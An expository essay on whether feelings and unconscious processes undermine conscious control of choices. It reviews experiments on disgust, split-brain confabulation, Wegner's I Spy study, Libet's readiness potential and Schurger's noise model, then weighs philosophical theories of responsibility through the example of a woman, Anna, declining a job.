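If feeling produces moral verdicts, making people disgusted should make their verdicts harsher. In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised highly suggestible students to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read an ordinary word, such as "often", and to forget the instruction. One story described Dan, a student representative who chose discussion topics that would interest both professors and students. Students rated his conduct at about 14 on a 100-point scale of wrongness when the story contained the trigger word, and about 3 when it did not. Some of them explained that Dan seemed to be "up to something".

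The experimenters knew where the feeling came from, and nothing in the story supported the explanation, so this experiment is much better evidence of invented reasons than dumbfounding is. But the average verdict was still close to "not wrong at all", only some students condemned Dan, and people who are easily hypnotised may be unusually ready to go along with a suggestion.

Most experiments on disgust have used simpler methods, such as bad smells or dirty desks, and they provide only weak evidence that disgust makes moral verdicts harsher. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies in 2015 and found that disgust made verdicts harsher by only 0.11 standard deviations. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect disappeared (−0.01).

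Eleven research teams later repeated an experiment on 57 people in which a bitter drink had made moral verdicts much more severe. They tested 1,137 people and found no reliable effect. Disgust unrelated to the act being judged therefore seems to have little or no influence on moral judgement. Disgust at the act itself could still matter, but the evidence for that is mostly correlational, as in Haidt's earlier study of Americans and Brazilians.

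### Brain damage and moral dilemmas

Studying patients with brain damage is another way to test whether feeling causes verdicts. In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues gave 50 short scenarios to six people with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers, and a baby's crying is about to give them away. The only way to save the group is to smother the baby. These patients were more likely to say they would do so than healthy people or people with damage elsewhere in the brain.

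The patients' answers differed from everyone else's only in cases like this one, where a person must do something terrible at close hand to prevent something worse. They gave much the same answers about less personal harms, and they also rejected personal harms that served only selfish ends. They had earlier shown reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers concluded that such emotions normally help stop people from approving of these acts.

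This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between disgust and condemnation, because the damage came before the verdicts. But the study included only six patients. Such patients also reject more unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, perhaps out of anger, so calling them "less emotional" is at best partly accurate.

The study also doesn't show whether reasons come after the verdict, because the researchers recorded only yes or no answers. A healthy person may refuse to smother the child because she cannot bear to hurt a baby. If she gives that as her reason, her feeling caused the verdict and her explanation is correct.

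### Verdicts that change beliefs

To show that a verdict produces reasons, experimenters need to change the verdict and see whether the reasons change too. In 2013, Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto had participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty is right or wrong in itself, with no mention of its consequences. The essays changed participants' moral views and also their factual beliefs. Those who read that executions are wrong in themselves became less inclined to think that executions deter crime.

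In the study of children left alone, people likewise thought a child was in more danger when they disapproved of the parent's errand. In both cases, people's moral views changed their factual beliefs, which they could then cite in support of those views. These are among the clearest signs that people form reasons to fit a verdict, and they don't depend on anyone being unable to give reasons. But the essays changed people's verdicts by argument, not by producing a feeling, so they support only the second half of Haidt's account.

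They also complicate Royzman's reply to Haidt. People who doubt that the siblings' act was harmless may condemn it for that reason, or their doubt may result from condemning it. To find out which, experimenters would have to convince some people that no harm could follow, without making incest less repellent to them, and see how many changed their verdict.

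## Does conscious intention start the action?

Anna may be wrong about why she declined the job, but she seems to know that she decided to decline it, and that she pressed "send" because of that decision. Some psychologists and neuroscientists doubt even this. They think the sense of having decided may be an explanation that people form once the action is under way. Their evidence comes from patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically separated, from experiments in which people feel they caused something they didn't, and from recordings of brain activity before a movement.

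### The chicken and the shovel

The *corpus callosum* is a bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards each hemisphere still receives its usual information but can pass little of it to the other. The left hemisphere receives what a person sees to the right of where they are looking, controls the fingers of the right hand and, in most people, produces speech. The right hemisphere receives what is on the left and controls the left hand. When experimenters flash a picture on the left, patients typically say they saw nothing, yet can point to a matching object with the left hand.

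Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux studied split-brain patients to see how people explain an action when they lack information about its cause. Gazzaniga describes their best-known trial in *The Split Brain Revisited* (1998). They showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to pick related pictures from a set. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked about the shovel, the answer had to come from his left hemisphere, which had not received the picture of the snow. He said that he needed the shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

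Here, unlike in the stockings experiment, the researchers had supplied the cause themselves, and the surgery had apparently kept information about it from reaching the part of the brain that produces speech. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that constantly looks for explanations of events, including the person's own behaviour.

He also cites a guessing game in which a light appears at the top of a screen 80 per cent of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses "top" will be right 80 per cent of the time. Most people look for a pattern instead and are right only 68 per cent of the time. They would get the same score by guessing "top" on a random 80 per cent of rounds (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). In split-brain patients, the right hemisphere settles on "top", while the left keeps looking for a pattern and offers theories about it.

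The shovel trial is good evidence that a person can explain their own action fluently and sincerely without any information about its cause. But the patient lacked that information because an operation had cut the corpus callosum, which would have carried it between the hemispheres in an intact brain. To extend the conclusion to Anna, Gazzaniga has to assume that healthy brains contain similar gaps between the processes that guide actions and those that explain them.

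### What newer tests of patients add

Researchers have studied fewer than a dozen split-brain patients in depth, and the operation is now rare. The patients also differ in which connections the surgeons cut and in how much language the right hemisphere can process.

In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto and colleagues challenged the textbook account of these patients. They tested two people whose connections between the brain's hemispheres had been completely severed. Both could report that something had appeared anywhere in view and identify it well above chance, whether they answered in words or with either hand. But they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious person.

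Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that two separate streams of consciousness could produce the same behaviour. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and one can pass cues to the other through tiny eye or face movements. One earlier patient could name digits flashed on the left but took longer for larger ones, and said he counted silently until a number "stood out". In a joint review, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), who included researchers from both sides, agreed that the evidence could not settle whether these patients have one conscious mind or two.

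The classic results have since reappeared in a new group of patients. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested three people whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. When an experimenter touched one of them, TJ, on the hand, she could always show where with the same hand (26 out of 26), but she could show the matching place on her other hand only 4 times out of 30. She also failed to copy a pattern of blocks with her right hand and said something was wrong with her vision, then quickly copied most of the patterns with her left. Her comment about her vision looks like another invented explanation, though Bekir and colleagues treat the episode as an anecdote.

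A fourth patient still had about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum. Six years after his operation he showed no sign of disconnection on any test. Santander, Bekir and colleagues report in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that brain scans of patients from the same group showed that such a remnant can preserve widespread coordination between the hemispheres.

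Gazzaniga's inference requires only that the snow had no influence on what the patient said, whether or not he had two minds. Pinto's results make this less certain, because some patients can apparently describe part of what the right hemisphere receives. The fourth patient raises a different difficulty, because if a centimetre of fibres is enough for the hemispheres to share information, people with intact brains are unlikely to have this gap between hemispheres.

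### Wegner's three conditions

The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that everyone infers their own agency, whether or not they have had surgery. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley start from Hume's point that people never observe causation itself. They see one billiard ball hit another and the second ball move, and conclude that the first moved it. Wegner and Wheatley argue that people feel they have willed an action when they conclude in the same way that a thought caused it, and that this depends on three conditions.

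The first condition is *priority*, which means that the thought must come shortly before the act. If a woman imagines emptying a bowl of soup over her boss, forgets about it, and then does it at a dinner days later, she will not feel that she willed it. Wegner and Wheatley estimate that the thought has to come within about 3 seconds of the act, or perhaps 30. The second condition is *consistency*, which means that the act must match the thought. The third is *exclusivity*, which means that the person is not aware of any other likely cause. Anna had just thought of declining when she pressed "send", the email matched that thought, and nobody else was touching the keyboard.

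All three conditions can hold even if the thought has no effect on the act. In Wegner and Wheatley's model, one set of unconscious processes produces the thought and another produces the act, and the two sets may or may not be connected. If they share a cause, the thought could regularly come before the act without contributing to it, just as a falling barometer comes before a storm.

People can also cause an act without feeling that they did. Wegner and Valerie Fuller had students rest their fingers under those of another person, who was secretly working with the experimenters. The experimenters told the students to sense that person's unconscious movements and press "yes" or "no" keys on that person's behalf in response to simple questions. The other person heard no questions, so the correct answers could come only from the students. The students answered 87 per cent correctly, but attributed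 37 per cent of the influence on those answers to the other person.

### The I Spy experiment

Wegner and Wheatley also tried to produce the opposite error. Each of 51 students sat facing another apparent participant, who was working with the experimenters. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse and moved a cursor around a picture of about 50 toys and other objects. About every 30 seconds, they heard music and had to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

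The students also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction. In four rounds, the accomplice received secret instructions to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard "swan" 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

Students rated these forced stops at 52 on average. They gave higher ratings when the word came 1 or 5 seconds before the stop than when it came much earlier or just afterwards, as the priority condition predicts. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, a review of this research, reports an average of 56 for stops that the students were free to make.

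The similarity between 52 and 56 is less impressive than it looks, because both are close to the middle of the scale. The students were unsure how much they had intended any of the stops, including their own. They were also moving the board with someone else, so they may have been rating their part in a joint action. Someone who helps carry a sofa may say they meant to put it down by the window, even if the other person chose the spot.

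Later researchers have mostly tested the idea with other tasks instead of repeating the experiment. Aarts and colleagues (2005) had people try to stop a square moving on a screen, when the computer might also have stopped it. People felt more responsible for the result if they had seen the final position beforehand. In another experiment by Wegner's group, people watched someone else's arms where their own would normally be, and felt more control over the arms' movements if they first heard matching instructions.

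These results support the claim that earlier thoughts affect the feeling of agency, but thoughts are probably not its only source. A rival theory holds that the brain predicts the sensations a movement should produce and compares them with the sensations that follow. This helps explain why a touch feels weaker when people produce it themselves. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, a 2026 review, argues that Wegner's theory cannot easily explain such effects and that researchers need to combine the two approaches.

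### The feeling of agency and agency itself

Even if Wegner is right about where the feeling comes from, people's intentions may still cause their actions. People infer that one billiard ball moved another, and they are usually right. Wegner's experiments show that, in unusual conditions, the feeling of agency can occur without actual agency, and vice versa. So Anna's feeling does not prove that her decision made her press "send", but the experiments don't show that her decision played no part.

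*Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism* makes this objection with an imagined experiment. The experimenters ask people to decide consciously when to flex a wrist, and to flex it in response to that decision. If people can do this, the decision, or the brain activity underlying it, helps cause the movement, just as a starting signal does in a reaction-time test.

The conscious decision could have had an effect even if, as a sceptic might answer, people would have flexed their wrists anyway because of an unconscious decision. If Anna's brother drove her to the interview, his driving is part of why she got there, even if she would otherwise have caught the bus.

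Wegner and Wheatley themselves mention a case in which an intention might cause an action without producing the feeling of willing it. Someone who plans to set off when the light turns green may later do so automatically, without thinking about it. They would feel little sense of will, although a conscious plan caused them to move.

### Libet's clock

The best-known evidence that the brain starts an action before the person intends it comes from the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet. In the early 1980s he asked people to watch a spot travel around a clock face and flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. After each movement, they reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of intending to move. Libet also recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow change in electrical activity at the scalp that precedes voluntary movements.

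| Average time before the movement | Event |
|---|---|
| 550 milliseconds | The readiness potential begins |
| 200 milliseconds | The person first feels the urge to move, according to their later report |
| 0 | The muscle becomes active |

Many readers concluded that the brain had decided about a third of a second before the person did. Libet accepted that the process starts unconsciously, but thought that people could still consciously stop it. In 2016 Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people could stop a movement once the readiness potential had begun. A computer turned on a red light when it detected the potential. People could usually cancel the movement if the light came more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have started. So the early activity does not commit a person to moving, though these people were responding to a light rather than changing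 their minds on their own.

The reported times are a weak point. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham had people press a button and played a beep a few hundredths of a second later. The later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press. A sound that comes after the press can't affect when the decision occurred, so people must partly work out the time afterwards. This supports Wegner's idea that the experience of deciding is partly an inference, but it also means that the experience is a poor measure of when the decision happened.

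In a 2021 meta-analysis, Moritz Braun and colleagues found the same order of events as Libet had. However, few studies had suitable measurements of both the brain activity and the reported urge, so the size of the gap between them remains uncertain.

### Predicting a button press

Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues reported a much longer gap in 2008. They scanned 14 people who pressed a button with the left or right hand whenever they felt the urge. A computer program could use patterns of activity in the front and middle of the brain to predict which button a person would press. It could do this about seven seconds before the person was aware of choosing, or perhaps ten seconds before if we allow for the delay in the scanner's signal.

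The program was right about 60 per cent of the time. Over 100 presses, that is about ten more correct predictions than guessing would give. If the brain had settled the choice seven seconds ahead and the scanner could read it clearly, the predictions should have been much better. The early activity may instead have reflected a slight leaning towards one hand, which people often overruled. It may also have reflected habits, because people are bad at choosing randomly. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska later predicted choices about as accurately in a similar task using only people's previous choices.

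### A build-up without an early decision

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed an explanation of the readiness potential in which nothing decides early. Their model resembles the drift diffusion model, but there is no evidence to accumulate, because one moment is as good as another for moving a finger. The level of activity *x* changes over each short interval Δ*t* by

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*) × Δ*t* + random noise

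Here *I* is a weak, steady push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point. The *leak*, *k*, pulls *x* back down. *x* fluctuates around an average of *I*/*k* until the noise happens to carry it up to a threshold, and the person moves.

Experimenters line up many movements and average the brain activity that came before them. This can produce a smooth build-up from random noise. Suppose someone sounds a horn whenever a wave reaches a mark on a pier. The average water level in the seconds before each horn will rise steadily, even though the sea was only moving up and down as usual.

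In the model, the average height of the activity above its usual level, at time *t* before the movement, is roughly

height at the threshold × e^(−*kt*)

If *k* is 0.5 per second, the average is already 14 per cent of its final height four seconds before the movement, 37 per cent two seconds before and 61 per cent one second before. These figures ignore the requirement that the level must not have reached the threshold earlier. On many other occasions the activity rose just as high and then fell back, but these aren't included in the average because no movement followed.

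So when the readiness potential seems to begin, a movement is only somewhat more likely than usual, and the brain has not yet decided anything. According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, a 2018 review, Schurger and colleagues place the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, which is close to when people say they first felt the urge.

They tested the model by interrupting people with clicks at unpredictable moments and asking them to move as quickly as possible when they heard one. Before the fastest responses, brain activity had already drifted toward the readiness potential. People could not have been preparing for a click they did not expect, so the drift was probably a chance fluctuation that brought them closer to the threshold.

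The model may still be incomplete. Schurger (2018) replaced its simple noise with slower fluctuations, which are more like those in real brains. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared people who chose when to skip a dull wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but the drop was larger when people chose the moment themselves. This suggests that some consistent preparation accompanies the random drift.

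The model also does not show that conscious intentions start movements. Crossing the threshold could be unconscious, and the urge might be a person's first awareness of it. The crossing and the urge are too close together in time, and reports of the urge are too imprecise, to establish which comes first.

Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential is. *Probing for intentions* (2025) describes its role in starting actions as contested, and concludes that its early part does not reflect people's awareness of preparing to move. *The performance of mind* (2026) makes the more basic objection to Libet's interpretation that his participants had consciously agreed to move a finger before any recordings began, so only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

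### When the choice matters

Libet's participants had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) asked whether the readiness potential also appears before choices people make for reasons. Participants repeatedly chose between two charities by pressing a button with the left or right hand. In some rounds, the charity they chose could receive $1,000. In the others, each charity would receive $500 whichever button they pressed.

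The usual readiness potential appeared when the choice made no difference, but was largely absent when it did. People also chose in line with their earlier ratings of the charities much more often when the money depended on their choice, so they evidently treated the two kinds of round differently.

Maoz and colleagues suggest that random fluctuations settle arbitrary choices, while people's judgements of value settle the ones that matter. If so, Libet's results may not apply to choices like Anna's. But the study was small, and a missing readiness potential does not show that conscious deliberation made the choice. Unconscious processes could have compared the charities without producing this signal.

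### Little at stake and little feeling

Almost all these experiments involved trivial movements, such as flexing a finger or stopping a cursor on a plastic swan. The participants had no reason to be afraid or angry, and they were not craving anything. Some participants in the charity experiment may have cared strongly about a cause, but the researchers did not test whether such feelings affected their choices.

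The results are therefore very weak evidence about whether feelings drive decisions. The brain activity that builds up before a finger movement is not an emotion, and an unconscious process need not be emotional. Someone who cites Libet to show that gut feelings caused Anna's decision is confusing the claim that a feeling caused her choice with the claim that she did not consciously control it. The experiments also cannot show whether strong emotion weakens conscious control, because none of them compared people who felt strongly with people who did not.

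They also concern the last few seconds before a movement, whereas Anna had two days to think about the job before the offer came. A random fluctuation might explain why she pressed "send" at 9.14 and not a few seconds later, but not why she turned the job down.

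## What the evidence implies for agency and control

Anna's friend started from a gut feeling and an invented reason, and concluded that Anna was never really in charge. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A feeling made Anna decline, and the reason she gives came afterwards.
2. Feelings do not respond to reasons.
3. A person controls a choice only if whatever produced it responds to reasons.
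4. So Anna did not control her choice.

Experiments on emotion and confabulation bear mainly on the first premise. That premise has consequences for control only when combined with the second, which people rarely state. If feelings can respond to reasons, Anna could have declined because of a feeling, invented the commute explanation later, and still have been in control of her decision.

### Two fears

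Suppose a man hears scraping at his window at night, feels afraid and picks up the phone to call the police. Then he looks out and sees a branch. His fear fades and he puts the phone down. Fear made him pick up the phone, but that fear depended on his belief that someone was outside.

Suppose a woman has a phobia of spiders. She knows the one in her bath is harmless, but she still can't make herself go in. Nothing she learns about spiders makes her less afraid.

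Fear caused what both of them did, so if only the woman lacks control, it can't be because a feeling caused her behaviour. The second premise is true only of her fear. Many feelings probably fall between the two, as when someone stays jumpy for ten minutes after seeing the branch. Even a persistent feeling may not determine the choice, since the woman might go in at once if her child slipped in the bath. Judging control therefore requires knowing how the whole process behind the choice would have responded to other reasons. Experimenters who frighten people and record their choices seldom test this.

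### Control as responsiveness to reasons

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza base their theory of moral responsibility on an idea much like the third premise. They call the control that responsibility requires *guidance control*. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008) explain in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, the act has to come from the person's own "mechanism", meaning the kind of process that produced it, and this mechanism has to respond to reasons in two ways:

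- **Receptivity.** In a range of imagined situations where there is sufficient reason to act differently, the person would recognise the reason, and the pattern has to make sense. Someone who could see that $5 million is too much for a concert ticket, but not that $6 million is, would fail this test.
- **Reactivity.** In at least one of those situations, the person would act differently for that reason.

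Suppose the company had offered Anna double the salary, or she had learned that the last two people in the post left because they were promoted. If she would have recognised reasons like these, and at least one would have led her to accept, she probably had guidance control. The definition doesn't require her to know what moved her, so she could have had guidance control even though a feeling moved her and she misreported why she declined.

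Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any, so one situation is enough for reactivity. The philosopher Alfred Mele objected with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. Fred misses his daughter's wedding, but he would have left the house if it were on fire. He therefore seems to meet the conditions for control, although his fear is crippling.

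Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answer that Fred's urge to stay in is strong but not irresistible, unlike that of someone who cannot resist or whose brain is being manipulated by someone else. They call Fred morally responsible for staying at home, but they would not blame him. This keeps their theory consistent, but it makes "responsible" a weak term. Fred's ability to flee a fire does not show that he could have left for a wedding. Asking how strong a reason he needs would be more informative, and Fischer and Ravizza suggest that a theory of blame could use this. If a modest pay rise would have changed Anna's mind, she had far more control than Fred.

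Todd and Tognazzini describe a different problem, in which an imaginary man, Tony, recognises that causing pain is a reason not to slap people, except when the pain is yours. He responds to reasons in general, but he cannot recognise the one that matters when he slaps you. Emotion might affect Anna similarly if unease left her able to compare salaries but unable to take in anything reassuring about the interviewer. One solution they consider is to require that the person could have recognised the reason that was actually present.

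### Huckleberry Finn

Feelings can also respond to reasons that deliberation misses. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that this is stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes, he can't do it, and he blames himself for being weak.

Nomy Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, calls this *inverse akrasia*. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, and it is inverse when the judgement is wrong and the act is right. On her reading, Huck has seen constant evidence during the weeks on the raft that Jim is a person like himself. He never reflects on this, but he finds himself apologising to Jim, which his society would think absurd. He is reluctant to betray Jim because of the same evidence. He therefore acts for the reason that makes his act right, without knowing that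 it does, and Arpaly thinks he deserves praise.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett reads Huck as merely soft-hearted, a boy who can't bear to see a man in chains and happens to do the right thing. Arpaly accepts that a blind reflex, like the fondness for animals with big eyes, would deserve no praise. Her verdict therefore depends on what Huck's feeling was responding to, and he could not discover that just by noticing how strong the feeling was.

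Paulina Sliwa's objection applies even if Arpaly reads Huck correctly. In *Moral worth and moral knowledge* (2015), she argues that a person deserves moral credit for an act only if they know it is right and do it partly for that reason. Huck believes his act is wrong. This is a serious objection to praising him, but a weaker objection to the claim that he responded to reasons, since people can respond to a fact without classifying it as a moral reason.

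Arpaly does not think that feelings are always wiser than principles, or that such cases need strong feelings. In a later paper, also called *Moral Worth*, she imagines Ted, who believes that drinking is immoral but buys a friend a drink because it will help her talk about a crisis. He acts for her sake, whether or not he feels much at the time.

Suppose Anna had listed the pros and cons, concluded that she should accept, and then found that she couldn't. According to a review of *Unprincipled Virtue* in Metapsychology, Arpaly thinks it can be rational to act against one's "best" judgement when that judgement rests on ignorance or error. If Anna was uneasy because the interviewer had been evasive, and she left that off her list, refusing may have been the more rational choice.

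### Does a person have to know what they are doing?

The friend could drop the claim that feelings don't respond to reasons and argue instead that people control a choice only if they know what caused it. Evidence that people misreport their reasons would then be directly relevant to whether they control their choices.

The philosopher Neil Levy defends a more limited requirement. Caruso (2015), in *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility*, summarises it as the claim that people are morally responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that make it good or bad. They need not be thinking about those facts at the time, but the facts must be easy to bring to mind and must influence what they do. Levy does not require people to know every cause of their behaviour, because then nobody would be responsible for anything. He also sets aside the work of Libet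 and Wegner, since he cares whether conscious deliberation affects what people do, not whether a conscious urge starts the movement.

Levy's argument relies on a theory of consciousness in which conscious information reaches many systems in the brain at once, so a person can check it against their other beliefs and values. Unconscious information reaches fewer systems, so it can guide only fairly rigid behaviour. His extreme example is Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who drove 23 kilometres and killed his mother-in-law, apparently while sleepwalking. A court acquitted him. Parks could follow a road, but he could not take in that he was stabbing someone who was begging him to stop.

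Levy uses two experiments to apply the requirement to people who are awake. In the first, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and the experimenters varied which one was the man. People preferred the man either way, and said that the quality he had was more important for the job. Levy argues that they could check this invented criterion against their values but not the sexism behind it, so they were not directly responsible for the sexism. His argument requires only that such cases are possible, so this result need not be typical.

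In the second, a small study from 1973, students training for the ministry passed a man slumped in a doorway. Sixty-three per cent of those with plenty of time stopped to help, compared with 10 per cent of those in a hurry. Those who walked past may not have realised how much the hurry affected them, but they knew the man seemed to need help. Levy therefore thinks they could be responsible for not stopping.

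Anna resembles the students, although turning down a job is not usually a moral matter, because she knew what she was refusing even if she didn't know how much her unease contributed to her decision. If she was really uneasy about the interviewer's foreign accent, she would be more like the people choosing a police chief, and on Levy's account she would not be directly responsible for the prejudice in her decision.

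Negligence is the hardest case for Levy. People sometimes blame those who did not realise they were doing anything wrong, according to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine. A father who forgets to collect his child from school is not conscious of leaving her there, and the other parent blames him for forgetting. Levy can sometimes trace the fault to an earlier conscious choice, such as ignoring a reminder, but there may have been no such choice.

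### Causes that nobody would accept as reasons

John Doris thinks unnoticed causes are a more serious threat. In *Précis of Talking to Our Selves*, Doris (2018) gives the example of elections, in which the candidate at the top of the ballot may gain several percentage points. Hardly anyone would defend a vote by saying "she was first on the list". He calls such a cause a *defeater*, meaning a cause that the person would not accept as a reason for the act if they knew about it. His sceptical argument is that a person whose act has a defeater is not exercising morally responsible agency, and that because observers can seldom be confident there was no defeater, they are not justified in holding the person responsible.

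This argument does not depend on how common defeaters are. Suppose being listed first raises a candidate's share of the vote from 48 to 51 per cent. At least three of every 51 people who voted for her, or about 6 per cent, would otherwise have voted differently, but nobody can tell which ones. Doris thinks this uncertainty matters because blaming someone unjustly is morally wrong. He adds that many small influences may act on the same choice.

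Strong desires often threaten agency less than influences a person would not accept as reasons. When Doris eats a doughnut he knows he will regret, he accepts its deliciousness as a reason for eating it. The desire overwhelms his judgement, whereas ballot order bypasses a voter's judgement. So if Anna had left the interview because she craved a cigarette, Doris could still regard leaving as her own act, provided that she was not addicted. A faint irritation left over from breakfast would threaten her agency more, because she would not accept it as a reason to refuse a job.

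Doris avoids scepticism about agency by denying that it requires accurate self-understanding. In his view, people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, even if they don't know what those values are. One act is poor evidence of a value, but a pattern over several years is better, because a long run of defeaters is unlikely to produce such a pattern by coincidence. Other people help to find the pattern, as when a friend points out that someone always comes home miserable from her "dream job". People also work out what they value by explaining themselves to each other.

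These explanations can help even when they are inaccurate. A mediocre professor who believes he is talented may work long enough hours to produce something good. Doris also cites a study in which cancer patients who felt more in control of their circumstances were less anxious and depressed. That is only a correlation, and being less depressed may have made patients feel more in control.

The main weakness of this answer is that other people can distort someone's values as well as reveal them. Doris uses choice blindness to show how readily people produce explanations for an audience, but in those experiments the audience had planted the opinion that people were explaining. In a commentary published with Doris's article, Mark Alfano warns that a bad listener may lead someone to accept an unflattering or incoherent description of themselves. A stable pattern also may not express a value, because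 a lifelong prejudice that someone would disown could produce one too.

### Acting to fit the story

The philosopher David Velleman goes further, arguing that people's accounts of themselves help to produce the behaviour they describe. Someone walking down a street who suddenly forgets where they are going will usually stop until they remember. Velleman takes this as a sign that people want to understand what they are doing, and therefore tend to do what makes sense given their view of themselves. A woman who tells herself "I'm off to bed" has an extra motive to go, because otherwise what she said will be false.

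Galen Strawson objects that not everyone sees their life as a story. The objection is only partial, because Velleman's walker needs to know only what he is doing now. A more serious problem is that an act can fit a person's story without responding to good reasons. To a man who thinks of himself as hot-tempered, shouting makes sense even when he has many reasons to stay calm.

Still, Velleman's idea helps explain how a reason given afterwards can constrain the next choice. On Altay and Mercier's account, Anna would look insincere if she now took a better job fifty minutes away. On Velleman's, taking it would also make less sense to Anna herself, even if nobody else remembered what she had said. If she wants to accept, she has to find a difference between the two jobs, perhaps that she could read on this train, or admit that the commute was never the problem.

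In a similar example from Doris, someone keeps a promise because she thinks of herself as a person who keeps promises, whether or not her record supports this. Such a constraint gives Anna more control if it makes her consider whether the commute matters to her. If she refuses the better job only to avoid contradicting herself, she is putting the story ahead of her reasons.

### Control before and between choices

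People can also influence their feelings and choices in advance. One method is *reappraisal*, changing how one thinks about a situation to change how one feels about it. In *Thinking like a trader selectively reduces individuals' loss aversion* (2009), Peter Sokol-Hessner and colleagues had people choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. Participants sometimes considered each choice on its own and sometimes imagined being a trader for whom it was one of many.

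The researchers expressed each person's loss aversion as a number, λ. In simplified form, a coin toss is worth

value = ½ × gain − ½ × λ × loss

where λ is 1 for someone who weighs losses and gains equally. Take a toss that could win $20 or lose $15. If λ is 1.5, its value is 10 − 11.25, or −$1.25, and the person should refuse. If λ falls to 1.2, the value is 10 − 9, or $1, and the person should accept. These values are only illustrations, but thinking like a trader did lower people's λ. It also reduced their skin conductance responses to losses relative to gains. *Thinking Like A Trader* (2019), a summary of this line of research, adds that the strategy reduced brain activity associated with loss aversion.

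The experiment shows that people can deliberately change both their choices and their arousal, but not that the calmer response caused the bolder choices. Someone who thinks of a gamble as one of many has a better reason to take it, because wins and losses tend to even out, and may feel calmer as a result. Either way, participants' reactions to losses could change, which is further evidence against the claim that feelings never respond to reasons.

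Another method is to make an *if-then plan*, which links a situation to a response, such as "If I feel uneasy about an offer, I will write down three questions and ring the company". The person decides consciously in advance, and the situation can then prompt the response without further thought. *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) combined 642 tests of such plans and found average effects on thoughts, feelings and behaviour of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations. This means a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than one without a plan about 58 to 68 per cent of the time. Plans worked better when people used the if-then form, rehearsed them and strongly wanted to reach the goal. Gollwitzer developed the technique, so independent tests are especially valuable.

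People who doubt they will keep to a plan can remove the option of breaking it or attach a penalty to doing so. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested this with smokers in the Philippines in a 2010 study. They offered some smokers an account where they could deposit money for six months, which they would lose if they then failed a nicotine test. Only 11 per cent signed up, but the whole group offered the account was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a group that wasn't offered it. If the offer helped only those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

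People can gain control over a longer period by giving some up at one moment. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. While tied up, he could not have acted on even a good reason to leave the mast, but he was carrying out a decision he had made for good reasons. This method depends on people foreseeing the urge they will need to resist, and calm people tend to underestimate how strong it will be.

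### What each position says about Anna

Suppose unease led Anna to decline, and she came up with the commute as her reason only afterwards but sincerely believed it. Whether she was in control of the decision then depends partly on where the unease came from.

| | It came from the interviewer's evasions | It came from a quarrel at breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer and Ravizza | She was in control if she could recognise reasons to accept and act on them | The same test applies |
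| Arpaly | She responded to a good reason, even if she can't name it | If refusing was the right choice, that was luck |
| Levy | She knew what she was refusing, so her mistake about the cause doesn't excuse her | The same |
| Doris | The refusal was an exercise of agency if it expressed her values, which a pattern of similar choices could show | It was not, if the quarrel decided it, because she would not accept that as a reason |
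| Velleman | She was acting as an agent if she declined because that made sense to her at the time | The same, even if she misunderstood her mood |

The conclusion Anna's friend drew would be right on Doris's account if the quarrel decided the matter. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, it would be right if nothing Anna might have learned about the job could have changed her mind. But Anna had two days before the offer came, and she could have used them to ask herself why she felt uneasy or to call one of the people who had left.
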